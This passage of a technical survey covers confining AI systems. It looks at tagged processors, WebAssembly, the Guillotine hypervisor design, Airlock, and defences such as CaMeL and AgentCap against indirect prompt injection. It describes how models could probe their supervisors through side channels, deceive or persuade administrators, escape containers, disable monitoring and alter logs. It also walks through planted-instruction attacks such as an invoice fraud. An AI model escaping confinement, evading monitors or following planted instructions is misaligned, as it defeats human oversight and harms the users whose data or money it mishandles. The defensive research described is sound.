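The SAFE project, which DARPA began funding in 2010, moved the type checks into the processor and let software define the rest of the rules. *Preliminary Design of the SAFE Platform* (DeHon, Karel and colleagues, 2011) describes a machine in which every word in memory and the registers consists of data and a pointer-sized tag. The tag can refer to a data structure of any size, so it can record a type, an owner, a list of people allowed to see the data, or all of these.

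For each instruction, a circuit called the tag management unit collects the tags of the instruction, its operands and the program's current position. It looks up this combination in a rule cache, a small store of recent decisions. If the combination is there, the entry gives the tag for the result, and the check takes no extra time because it runs alongside the calculation. If not, the processor calls a trusted program, the tag manager, which checks the combination against the full policy. If the policy allows the instruction, the manager adds an entry to the cache and restarts the instruction. Otherwise, it reports a violation.

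With suitable rules, the machine can track how information flows as well as control access. For example, adding a public 7 to a secret 5 gives a secret 12. This appears to solve a problem that CHERI could not solve in the earlier example, where a hijacked inference program could send out the whole model in 4 KiB pieces. On SAFE, an operator could label the weights as secret. Anything computed from them, including a scrambled copy, would inherit the label, and the output service could refuse to send it.

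A model's answers are also computed from its weights, so they would be labelled secret too, and the service would have to refuse them all. A trusted routine would therefore have to remove the label from genuine answers, which requires telling them apart from disguised pieces of the model. Under CHERI, the output service had to make the same judgement. DeHon and colleagues acknowledged that any realistic system has to remove labels somewhere, and they regarded doing this safely as an open research problem. Labels would be more useful for a customer's private document, which an agent could read but not send to anyone outside a stated list. The accelerator would still have to preserve the labels, and today's GPUs do not carry them.

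They also warn that it is "dangerously misleading" to let hostile code handle secrets and rely on labels to stop the secrets from leaving, because the code can leak them through timing. SAFE therefore also checks whether a program has the right to read data, so a program that adds two numbers needs permission to read both.

*A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (Azevedo de Amorim, Collins et al., 2015) gives a machine-checked proof that secret inputs cannot influence public outputs on a simplified version of SAFE. The proof does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes. The simplified machine has a handful of instructions and a one-entry rule cache, and it runs one program at a time. The researchers originally hoped to verify all the critical system services, but this proved too ambitious. In practice, a user would have to trust the hardware, the tag manager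 and whoever wrote the rules.

SAFE also needed new programming languages and a new operating system, which made it harder to adopt than CHERI. Some of the same researchers then attached the tag unit to a conventional processor design. *PUMP* (Dhawan, Vasilakis and colleagues, 2014) reported that enforcing one policy typically slowed 28 test programs by 10–40%. In *Architectural Support for Software-Defined Metadata Processing* (2015), the same hardware enforced four policies, including memory safety and the separation of code from data. This flexibility is the best argument for programmable tags, because an operator can install a better rule without waiting for a new chip.

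CoreGuard, made by Dover Microsystems, is a commercial descendant of this work. Draper, a research laboratory that developed the design before Dover did, traced it to SAFE in a set of slides (Draper, 2016). *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (Turner, 2026) relays Dover's claims that CoreGuard checks every instruction against programmable "micropolicies" and has withstood government red-team exercises, in which hired attackers try to break a system. Dover also says it holds 17 patents and that the chipmaker NXP engaged it in 2018 for embedded processors, such as those in industrial equipment. None of these claims is a measurement, and embedded processors are very different from the servers that run large models.

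### Loki and the compromised kernel

Most protections stop working once an attacker controls the kernel. CHERI also relies on the kernel to manage page tables correctly. This weakness is pressing for AI confinement because models can now help find kernel flaws, as they did in FreeBSD and macOS.

*Hardware Enforcement of Application Security Policies Using Tagged Memory* (Zeldovich, Kannan and colleagues, 2008) presents Loki, a processor designed to keep enforcing a security policy after the kernel has been compromised. Loki attaches a 32-bit tag representing a policy to every 32-bit word of physical memory, or a single tag to a whole page when all its words share the same policy. The system lists the tags each running program may read, write or execute, and the processor checks every memory access against a small cache of that list.

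Only a security monitor, which runs in a processor mode more privileged than the kernel's, can change the tags and the lists. The kernel still manages the page tables, but a corrupt kernel gains little by mapping one user's memory into another user's program. The tag is attached to the physical memory, so the processor still blocks the access.

"Hardware Enforcement of Application Security Policies Using Tagged Memory" (2008) describes a prototype processor, Loki, and a version of the experimental operating system HiStar adapted to run on it. The amount of code that had to be correct for the system to be secure fell from 11,600 lines to 5,200, and most test programs ran 0–4% slower. If an attacker took over the kernel, a malicious application could leak the data of users who had run it, but other users' data stayed protected.

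The attacker could still halt the machine, and two cooperating programs could still communicate through covert channels. Most device drivers also remained inside the trusted monitor. Zeldovich and colleagues proposed using tags or an IOMMU to limit what devices could read and write, but had not built this. They also had no formal proof and relied on inspecting the code by hand. Even so, Loki is valuable evidence that hardware can remove the kernel from the trusted computing base for some guarantees with little slowdown.

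### WebAssembly, types without new hardware

WebAssembly is a typed instruction set for a virtual machine, so it can run on existing processors. Compilers turn C, Rust and other languages into WebAssembly modules, and a program called a runtime translates each module into the real processor's instructions. Browser makers introduced WebAssembly in 2017 so that web pages could run fast programs from untrusted sources. Operators face a similar problem when they run scripts written by an agent.

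Before running a module, the runtime validates it by working out the type of every value in each function from the declared types. It rejects the whole module if any instruction could receive a value of the wrong type. An instruction that adds two integers can therefore never receive a floating-point number, so the processor doesn't have to check for this while the program runs.

A module gets a block of bytes numbered from zero, called its linear memory. The runtime ensures that every load and store falls inside this block, because types alone would not stop the module from reading beyond it. The runtime keeps the module's code and return addresses elsewhere, where the module cannot overwrite them. When the module calls a function through a computed index, the runtime looks up the index in a table and checks that the function has the expected type.

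A module also starts with no access to files, the network or any device. It can call only the functions that the host program supplies. The word-counting script from the first section could run with a single such function, which returns the next part of the document. In this respect WebAssembly behaves much like a capability system.

A C pointer inside the linear memory is still a plain number, though. An overflow in an image decoder can corrupt anything else in the same module, so an operator who wants to isolate the decoder has to give it its own module.

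WebAssembly's main drawback is that the operator must trust a lot of software. The validator is fairly simple, but the compiler that produces the final machine code is large and optimizes heavily. If it wrongly removes one bounds check, a hostile module may be able to read or change the runtime's own memory, and browser makers have had to fix flaws of this kind. The operator must also trust the functions that the host supplies, the operating system and the processor. Noh and colleagues tried using Arm's memory tags to enforce sandboxing, but found no clear gain in speed over existing software methods.

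### The four approaches compared

In the table, the column on devices covers both a program's commands to a device and the device's own accesses to memory.

| Approach | What is checked | Certain or probabilistic | What must be trusted | Are devices covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities (CHERI) | The validity tag, bounds and permissions of the pointer, at every access | Certain | The processor, the software that hands out capabilities, and the page tables | Commands to devices, yes; the devices' own accesses, no |
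| Memory tagging (Arm, Apple) | Whether the 4-bit tags of the pointer and the memory match | Certain for overflows into a neighbour with a different tag; otherwise about 94% | The processor, the allocator, the kernel, and the secrecy of the tags | No; on AmpereOne, devices have no knowledge of tags |
| Programmable tags (SAFE, Loki) | Tags on data and instructions, against rules set by software | Certain, if the rules are right | The processor and the tag manager or security monitor; in Loki, most drivers too | Loki's tags can protect control registers; limits on the devices' own accesses were only proposed |
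| Typed code (WebAssembly) | Types before the program runs, and memory bounds while it runs | Certain, if the runtime is correct | The validator, compiler, host functions, operating system and processor | Commands pass only through host functions; the devices' own accesses are unchecked |

An operator can combine these schemes because they check different things. For example, an agent's scripts could run as WebAssembly inside a runtime that uses memory tagging, on a server already on sale. A script trying to exploit a bug in the runtime would then have to get past the tag checks, which would stop most such attempts. A CHERI processor would stop every attempt that went outside a pointer's bounds.

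## The case for running AI on physically separate processors

CHERI's operating system, Loki's security monitor and a WebAssembly runtime run on the same processor as the programs they confine. Mickens and colleagues think this is too risky when the confined program is a powerful AI. Their design, Guillotine, runs the model and the software that supervises it on separate processor cores with separate memory.

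Proponents of separate processors mainly worry that a model could study the software that confines it. Programs that take turns on a core share its caches and its predictors (circuits that guess which instructions will come next), and each program leaves traces there that another can sometimes read. A model that read enough of these traces might work out how its supervisor operates and find a way past it. Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, gave a broader reason to take the proposal seriously. Many proposed AI safety policies have no robust technical enforcement, and smarter models may learn to avoid them.

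### How Guillotine divides the machine

A hypervisor is a program that runs several operating systems on one computer and keeps them apart. It normally runs on the same cores as those systems, in a more privileged mode, and uses an extra set of page tables to control which memory each system gets. Mickens and colleagues instead reserve some cores for the hypervisor and others for the model. Each group has its own caches and main memory, and no bus (the wiring that carries addresses and data) runs from a model core to the hypervisor's memory. A hostile program on a model core can still compute an address in that memory, but the core cannot send a request there. The model cores therefore need neither the extra page tables nor the privileged mode, which makes them simpler than ordinary server cores.

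Hypervisor cores have buses to the model cores. The hypervisor can use these buses to pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, erase its caches and predictors, or switch it off.

The hypervisor also locks the pages that hold the model's machine code, so the model cannot change them or make any other page executable. Mickens and colleagues want to stop a model from adding code that makes it more capable, and they note that Apple already protects its kernel in a similar way with little extra hardware. But an interpreter, such as Python's, reads its instructions as data, so if the operator has installed one on the model cores, an agent can still write a script and run it there. The lock would also stop most WebAssembly runtimes from working on a model core, because they generate machine code when they load a module, unless somebody compiled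 the modules in advance.

A detector, which Mickens and colleagues treat as a black box, looks for misbehaviour. If it raises an alarm, the operators can restrict the model's access to devices, disconnect the power and network cables, or, as a last resort, destroy the data centre by fire or flooding.

### Ports as capabilities

To use a device, a model core writes a request into the memory it shares with the hypervisor, then sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a hypervisor core pause its current work and respond. The hypervisor core reads the request and checks whether it is reasonable. If so, it operates the device itself, puts the result in the shared memory and interrupts the model core. A separate circuit limits how often interrupts can arrive, so that a model cannot tie up the hypervisor by sending too many.

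Mickens and colleagues call each of these channels a port and define it as a capability. The hypervisor grants each port, which lets the model use one particular device. A model with a port for one network card cannot use a second card. The hypervisor can also attach conditions. When it opens a network connection for a model, it presents a certificate warning the other computer that it is connecting to a potentially dangerous AI. It also refuses to connect to another Guillotine machine, in case the two models try to improve each other.

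This resembles the sealed output service in the CHERI example, except that Guillotine's hypervisor, not the processor, must track which ports it has granted. Guillotine uses the capability idea only at the boundary with devices.

Physical separation creates no boundaries inside the model's own memory, which the model's software may organise in any way. A hijacked image decoder could therefore read any weights stored there, and the hypervisor would have to detect them leaving through a port. An operator could in principle get both kinds of protection by using CHERI processors as the model cores.

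### Core slicing, a relative with measurements

Guillotine exists only as a design, but researchers have built similar systems for ordinary cloud computing. *Core slicing* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2023) observes that large cloud providers already give most virtual machines whole cores and a fixed amount of memory. Once such a machine is running, the hypervisor does little except isolate it from other virtual machines. The paper proposes a small hardware mechanism to do this instead.

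Each customer gets some of the computer's cores, memory ranges and devices. Every core has about ten filter registers, which list the addresses it may use. A short trusted program fills in these registers and locks them before the customer's operating system starts. No software on the core can then change them until the core resets, even in the core's most privileged mode. Only a manager on a separate core can order a reset.

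All the slices use the same memory chips, so the separation depends on the filters working, whereas Guillotine's model cores have no bus to the hypervisor's memory. However, core slicing is much closer to existing hardware. Zhou and colleagues ran it on an off-the-shelf RISC-V board, because RISC-V processors already have lockable registers of this kind. The board could not reset one core at a time, so securely locked slices could not be changed until the whole machine restarted. It also had no IOMMU.

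Programs in a slice ran as fast as on a bare machine. Zhou and colleagues also built a version for Intel servers, without the security, to compare with ordinary virtual machines. The virtual machines ran 10–12% slower on two of the tests. On the RISC-V board, one program slowed by almost 50% when a neighbouring slice filled the cache they shared. After the team divided the cache between the slices, no program slowed by more than 5%. The remaining slowdown came from competition for the memory controller, so one slice could still affect another's timing, which Lampson would have counted as a covert channel.

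The design seems to need little extra hardware. Doubling the number of filter registers on a small processor design added 3% to its circuitry, and the reset mechanism added another 1.7%. The trusted software is 4,826 lines long. Slices need unbroken stretches of memory, which might be hard to find in a busy data centre, so Zhou and colleagues checked two months of records from a Microsoft cluster. Fewer than 0.3% of the virtual machines would have lacked a large enough stretch, and none would have if each slice could use three stretches.

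### What separation removes and what it leaves

The evidence that separate cores stop leaks is strong. *Sharing is leaking* (Castes and Baumann, 2024) lists more than 30 processor flaws disclosed since 2018 that broke the isolation between programs. Only one leaked data between cores badly enough for the manufacturer to issue an advisory and cloud providers to respond. In *Quarantine*, Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues (2023) moved a hypervisor to its own core on ordinary servers and concluded that this stopped 24 of the 27 known attacks of one major kind on Intel chips. Most of the flaws are in the processor's fastest circuits, which designers place beside the core that uses them, so each core has its own copy. Separation should therefore also block leaks through many flaws that nobody has found yet, which a patch cannot do.

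Hertogh and colleagues had to leave 297 of about 12,000 functions on the guest's core, because ordinary processors need a little hypervisor code there. Guillotine would remove even those functions, along with the shared cache and memory controller. A model could still measure how long the hypervisor takes to answer a request.

The ports are a more serious weakness. The model controls every byte of the requests that the hypervisor has to interpret. An attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw found with Claude just by sending packets to the file server, without sharing any memory with it. A similar bug in Guillotine's hypervisor would let a model attack it through the shared region, without using any connection the design forbids.

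Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor's developers to prove its code correct, as others have done for seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Guillotine's hypervisor could be unusually simple, since it does not have to divide cores or memory among competing guests. But it operates the devices itself, so it needs their drivers, and a GPU driver is far larger than seL4. Unless someone finds a way to keep that driver outside the hypervisor, a complete proof seems unlikely soon.

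The other gap is that people can be deceived or make mistakes. Five of Guillotine's seven administrators must agree to loosen a model's restrictions, while only three must agree to tighten them. A model would have to deceive five people to get out by that route. It might more easily persuade a technician to connect an extra cable, so Mickens and colleagues also call for tamper-evident hardware and regular inspections. Separation doesn't help either when the operator grants a port by mistake. A hypervisor core with the same wrong settings as in Anthropic's July 2026 incidents would have passed the models' traffic along.

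### What anyone has built since

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working Guillotine or measurements of one. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent system for AI agents, designed after incidents in which agents escaped from containers and virtual machines and in some cases disabled monitoring or altered logs.

Airlock puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and the hardware protects the supervisor's memory from both the agent and the computer's main operating system. The agent can reach the outside only through a file system and a network socket. The supervisor serves both, checks each request against the user's policy, and records it. The supervisor also keeps the real passwords and access keys. The agent gets fake ones, which the supervisor replaces with the real ones in approved requests,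 so an agent that takes over its whole virtual machine still cannot read the real keys.

The two channels do much the same job as Guillotine's ports, but the two virtual machines may share cores, and Abdollahi and colleagues say some timing and covert channels remain. The supervisor also includes a complete Linux kernel, which is much more code to trust than Mickens and colleagues envisage. Airlock confines the agent program and its tools, but not the model, which the agent typically contacts over the network. It therefore offers no evidence about GPU traffic. Processors with the necessary Arm features were not yet on sale, so the speed tests ran on a development board that imitated those features in software.

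### What separation costs

Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to run, and suggest that the law could compensate operators by reducing their liability if something goes wrong. They give no figures for the added expense, but we can get some idea of it from related systems.

| System | What it separates | Cost in computation | Cost in device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
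| Quarantine (Hertogh and colleagues) | Hypervisor and guest, on different cores | 11% on a set of operating-system tests | A web server handled about 23% fewer requests with 10 to 28 processors |
| Core-gapped machines (Castes and Baumann) | The same, for guests that do not trust the hypervisor | Little or none | Through the host: up to twice the delay and 30–70% less network throughput. Direct: 10–20 microseconds more delay |
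| Core slicing (Zhou and colleagues) | Cores, memory and devices | None | Guests use their devices directly |
| Airlock (Abdollahi and colleagues) | Agent and supervisor, in different virtual machines | Not the focus of the tests | Under 15% for files and short messages, but 51–70% less network throughput |

Running AI on separate processors leaves little hardware idle. In tests by Castes and Baumann, one host core could serve 63 guest cores doing heavy computation, so the supervisor took less than 2% of the machine. The share depends on the workload, and in web-server tests by Hertogh and colleagues, a single host core became a bottleneck beyond 28 processors. They measured a slowdown of 11%, while the usual alternative, Linux's default patches for known flaws, nearly doubled the running time of the same set of tests on an Intel server.

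Device traffic is the main difficulty. Some systems kept close to full network speed by letting guests use devices directly. Mickens and colleagues forbid this because the hypervisor could not then examine each request, so Guillotine would presumably perform more like the slower systems in the table. For AI, the slowdown would depend on how often the inference program has to contact the GPU.

Engineers who send GPU commands to another computer face a similar problem. *Gleam* tested a small Llama model and an image generator both directly on a GPU server and with their commands sent to it over a local network, and found that the network always added some overhead. *Characterizing Network Requirements for GPU API Remoting in AI Applications* (2024) estimates this overhead as roughly the sum of the delays before each command reaches the GPU, because the GPU does most of the work in an AI program.

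Suppose a model takes 20 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and the operator will accept a 5% slowdown, or 1 millisecond per token. In the tests by Castes and Baumann, a guest core that needed help from the host core waited about 26 microseconds before it could resume. At that rate, the program could make 38 requests per token and stay within the limit. If it sent 500 GPU commands per token and waited for the hypervisor each time, it would lose 13 milliseconds, a slowdown of 65%. If it bundled the commands into ten requests, it would lose about a quarter of a millisecond.

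So the waiting is manageable if programmers reorganise the software. But the hypervisor would still have to examine all 500 commands, and nobody has measured how long a useful examination takes. Large models are also a problem because they have to be split across GPUs. Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes of weights, for example, do not fit on one GPU, so several GPUs have to exchange intermediate results for every token, normally over fast direct links. Sending those exchanges through a hypervisor core would slow them badly, but keeping the direct links would let data move between GPUs without passing through the hypervisor.

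### Objections from practitioners

Edera's *Rethinking AI Hypervisors for Modern ML Workloads* reports on a reading group at the company, which sells hypervisors. The group liked the idea that a hypervisor for AI could be much simpler than a general one. But it thought that passing all GPU traffic through hypervisor cores could create serious bottlenecks, and complained that Mickens and colleagues had not addressed this. Measurements from the related systems support that complaint.

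Edera also objects that each new kind of model might need its own misbehaviour detector, which would undermine Guillotine as a general method of containment. This is a good reason not to rely on the detector, but the physical separation works the same way for any model. The group's objection about agents is harder to answer, because an agent with permission to change a company's code or manage its servers can do a lot of damage through the ports it was given. It could do the same through its capabilities on a CHERI machine.

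## The objection that granted authority matters more than memory

Edera's point about agents is part of a wider objection that the access people deliberately give an AI system may be more dangerous than any access it could steal. Suppose an agent with the right to send e-mail sends a company's customer list to a stranger. Every memory access is in bounds, and capabilities do not record why they were granted, so a CHERI processor allows the e-mail.

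It is easy to confuse three questions about an action like this.

| Question | What decides it | The e-mail to a stranger | Can hardware settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the access in bounds? | The address and the capability the program uses | Yes | Yes, at every access |
| Is it authorised? | The rules the owner has set | Yes, if the owner allowed e-mail to anyone | Only if the rule concerns memory, a device or a whole service; rules about recipients or amounts need software |
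| Is it what the owner wanted? | The owner's purpose | No | No |

### Hardy's compiler

Programs took authorised but unwanted actions long before AI agents existed. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's engineers had given a compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

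Hardy blamed the problem on the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to state which one it was using. He called such a program a confused deputy. Of the obvious fixes, checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people who had a right to use it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The last version of the file-opening rule that Hardy wrote out contained 14 logical operators.

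In a capability system, the company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would pass in another for the debugging output. The compiler would use each capability for its own purpose. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

### Agents that follow planted instructions

An agent is a deputy too, and it is easier to confuse than a compiler. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as one stream of text, so an attacker can change what it does by planting instructions in a document. This is called indirect prompt injection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise recent e-mails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the e-mails tells the agent to forward a private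 message to an outside address. The attack requires only the rights to read and send mail, which the agent already has.

Researchers disagree about what the term "confused deputy" covers. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it whenever planted content makes an agent use its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for cases where the person giving the order lacks a permission that the agent has, as when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. The two cases need different remedies. Limiting an agent to its user's permissions would stop it from revealing the salaries but not from forwarding the private message, because its user is allowed to send e-mail.

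The best evidence for the objection is how often models follow planted instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the task. On average, 12 cheaper models attempted the action 60% of the time and 15 flagship models 19% of the time, although at least one flagship never did. These figures count attempts in a sandbox, not successful thefts. Each attempt was an ordinary tool call, so better memory protection would not have lowered either figure.

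Mellafe Zuvic also read the source code of three popular toolkits for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checked whether the values in a call were authorised. If an agent has a tool for changing the account that receives a merchant's payouts, the toolkit will by default run that tool with any account number in the right format.

### A worked example

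Suppose a small company asks its agent to pay this month's invoice from its paper supplier. The agent has three grants.

| Grant | As the company gave it | A narrower version | A useful task the narrower version would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read e-mail | The whole mailbox | Messages from the supplier | Finding a copy of the invoice that a colleague forwarded |
| Send e-mail | To anyone | To the bookkeeper | Asking the supplier about a mistake in the invoice |
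| Pay | Any account, up to £5,000 | Accounts on an approved list, up to £5,000 | Paying a new plumber whose account number is only on the invoice |

An attacker sends a convincing copy of the invoice, with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks and giving a new account number. The agent reads it and pays £1,800 into the attacker's account. It has used only its rights to read e-mail and to pay, and the amount is within the limit. On a CHERI machine, every pointer stays in bounds. On Guillotine, the hypervisor receives a correctly formed request through a port that it granted for this purpose. A limit of one payment a month would not help either, since the false payment takes the place of the real one.

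The approved list would have prevented the theft, but it would also have blocked the payment to the plumber, and to the paper supplier if it really had changed banks. The company could have a person approve each exception, but this check weakens as people get used to approving. According to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), one vendor reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who approves requests that often is unlikely to check an account number carefully.

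The approved list applies least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents need it at several levels: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what values the agent passes to it, how much data comes back, and what the agent can hand on to a sub-agent. In the invoice example, the current step does need the payment tool, so only a check on the values would catch the theft. A sealed entry point on a CHERI machine controls only whether a program can call the payment service, so it would not prevent the theft.

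Letting a model choose its own tools doesn't produce least privilege. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often picked a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, particularly after a temporary failure. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out an agent's permissions afresh for each task, which is practical because the task arrives as text that a computer can process. An agent cannot misuse a credential that nobody issued, however capable it becomes. But a person or program still has to interpret the task correctly, and a manipulated request could result in more permissions than the job needs.

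### How much capabilities help

Miller and colleagues have a good answer to Hardy's original case. A capability joins a resource's name to the right to use it, so nobody can direct a deputy to a file they could not use themselves. Miller and colleagues concluded that this common kind of confusion "simply cannot occur", but they did not claim more than that. A deputy that holds several capabilities must still remember what each one is for, and no security model can stop people from writing bad programs.

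In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk worked out mathematically how much of the confused-deputy problem remains. They defined a small programming language in which an attacker's code runs alongside a deputy's. They consider a program free of confused-deputy attacks if, for every sensitive item, either the attacker cannot influence what the deputy writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly. Capabilities prevent the attack on the compiler because the attacker has to supply the capability for the file.

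Capabilities do not prevent an attack in which the deputy uses a capability it already has and the attacker influences only the value it writes. Rajani and colleagues compare this to a web server that copies a visitor's text into a database the visitor cannot write to. The influence can be as slight as a yes-or-no setting that decides which of two numbers the deputy writes. They proved that capabilities alone stop every attack if the deputy never holds a capability for a sensitive item that the attacker couldn't write to. But they acknowledge that this condition would make their language useless for almost any practical purpose, since a deputy exists to do things its callers cannot.

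The invoice theft is an attack of this remaining kind. The agent pays from the company's account with the company's authority, and the attacker supplies only an account number. The bank could replace account numbers with unforgeable capabilities for paying into particular accounts. But the attacker could legitimately hold a capability for paying into their own account and attach it to the invoice. The agent would still have to know to pay suppliers only through capabilities from the company's own records.

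Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance, meaning where each value came from and who could have influenced it. The attack fails if the program blocks writes of an attacker's value to a sensitive place. They proved that full tracking, which also covers the attacker's influence on the deputy's choices, stops all confused-deputy attacks in their language. SAFE could apply rules like these in hardware, but most of the work for agents so far has been in software.

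### Agent software that limits authority

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gateway between an agent and its tools. Before each tool call, a separate program checks the request against the owner's policy and, if it passes, issues a signed token for one action on one resource. The token works like a capability, but a cryptographic signature protects it instead of the hidden tag that CHERI uses. In the paper's example banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. The agent must check the balance first, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's own request. An account number found only in an e-mail would fail this check.

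CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. One model turns the user's request into a short program. A second model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies a policy before passing a value to a tool. Text planted in an e-mail can corrupt a value but not add a step to the program.

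*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) works one level lower, on the commands and scripts that an agent runs on a Linux computer. The Linux kernel enforces limits the owner can fix in advance, such as which folders a script may read. A supervisor program checks actions that depend on what the script does, such as which server it tries to contact. The supervisor can also restrict the type of web request and the page requested, because an attacker may have an account on the same server that the agent legitimately uses.

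Sandlock can also split a job into stages that have different rights and pass data through pipes. For example, the stage that reads an untrusted web page might have no network access, while the stage with network access cannot open private files. This gives designs like CaMeL a boundary that the kernel enforces. But a hijacked stage can still send misleading data through its pipe, and the owner has to divide the job sensibly.

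The published tests give some idea of each design's drawbacks. The tests of AgentCap and CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work and 949 combinations of a task with a planted attack. The CaMeL figures come from *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026), which compared CaMeL with the CapLite design on 15 open-weight models.

| Design | Tested with | Attacks that succeeded | Cost |
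|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap | GPT-4o | 5%, down from 46% | Ordinary tasks completed fell by 3.1 percentage points |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4 | None, down from 33% | Ordinary tasks completed fell by 7.2 percentage points |
| CaMeL | 15 open-weight models | 0.14%, down from 17% | Completed 25% of ordinary tasks instead of 59%, and used 94,000 tokens per task instead of 28,000 |
| CapLite | The same 15 models | None, down from 17% | Completed 28% of ordinary tasks, with 17,000 tokens |
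| Sandlock | Ten checks of its rules | None | About 5 milliseconds to start; 35 microseconds more for a small network exchange through the supervisor |

The poor CaMeL result probably understates how well the design can work. Thirteen of the models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, and small models often could not write a program that ran. The worst small model failed in 68% of attempts. CaMeL's designers had tested it mainly with large hosted models, which should do much better.

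A more basic limit is that CapLite allows an action only if the user's request states the recipient, the amount and any other value that determines whom or what the action affects. If the user describes a recipient without naming them, as with the new plumber, CapLite stops and asks the user. Those cases counted as failures in the test.

Enforcement adds little delay. Each of AgentCap's checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds, and a database ran at full speed inside Sandlock. The main drawback is that enforcement blocks useful work, and some of that loss looks unavoidable. Costa and colleagues built a planner called FIDES that labels data by how far the agent can trust it and hides untrusted text from the main model. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, and it completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o than a simple agent under the same kind of enforcement. But when a user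 asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the agent has to read the items to know what to do. If outsiders can add items, the owner must either let untrusted text direct the agent or give up the task. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured how the arrangement of several agents affects this loss of useful work, and found a limit to how much a better arrangement can recover.

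The quality of the rules matters as much as their enforcement. Xu and colleagues tested a defence called Progent, in which the agent's own model writes the policy, and attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies in advance from descriptions of the tools and tasks. Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o used values the researchers had forgotten to protect. Others only tried to put a false statement in the agent's answer, which no check on tool calls would catch.

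Their attacks also did not adapt to the defence. Mellafe Zuvic tested adaptive attacks on a small scale with ScopeGate, a similar gateway that checks values against lists set by the operator. A model attacked it over 40 rounds and saw the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate blocked them all. That is encouraging, but 40 rounds is very few for an automated attacker.

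### Nadella's case for treating models as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive brought the objection to a much wider audience with *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026). He argues that companies should treat frontier models, open or closed, as they treat powerful employees. Any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes, and an attacker can compromise it, so his argument does not assume that models are malicious. Companies already manage this risk in people by establishing who they are, limiting their privileges and logging what they do. Nadella wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it" by keeping the controls on access and actions outside the model. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) highlights his demand that an authorised person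 always be able to stop a model mid-task.

The comparison fits the invoice example well. A company worried about a dishonest clerk limits which accounts the clerk can pay and spends little time on the memory of the clerk's computer. But AI models now find unknown flaws in software, which few clerks can do. Nadella himself relies on the 1970s principle that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. AgentCap's gateway and Sandlock's supervisor are ordinary programs. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker cannot get around the gateway, and Wang and Zheng exclude flaws in the Linux kernel. If an agent can run code on the same machine, those assumptions need a strong boundary in memory, which capability hardware offers.

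Hardware can also support finer grants than the payment example suggests. In *Adopting Memory-Safety and Fine-Grained Compartmentalisation with CHERI*, Chisnall, who co-founded a company that makes CHERI processors, describes how CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for very small processors, uses sealed capabilities to represent rights that software defines, such as permission to connect to one particular server. The processor prevents anyone from forging or altering a sealed capability, and the network software checks what it permits. An auditor can list all these rights before the device ships. In one demonstration, the compartment that set the clock could contact only a public time service. This suits a device with a fixed job, but an agent's job changes with each request, so somebody would have to issue new sealed capabilities as it worked, and would face the same choice between the attacker's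 account and the plumber's.

The July 2026 incidents support both sides. Stronger memory isolation might have contained OpenAI's models, depending on the flaw they exploited, but it would not have stopped Anthropic's models from using an internet connection that was already open to them.

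## What has been proved about capability confinement

The gateways and supervisors that limit an agent's authority need a memory boundary that holds against any program the agent might write. Testing cannot establish this, because testers can run only some of the possible programs. Researchers have proved that such a boundary holds for two complete CHERI instruction sets, one of them Arm's. They have also verified the circuits of a few CHERI processors, all too small to run a large model.

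### Boebert's argument

The claim that capability machines cannot confine programs goes back largely to a 1984 paper by Earl Boebert. He considered two rules from military security. A program may read only data at or below its clearance, and may write only to places at or above it. Together, the rules stop secrets from moving down to programs with lower clearance, even if a program with high clearance is hostile.

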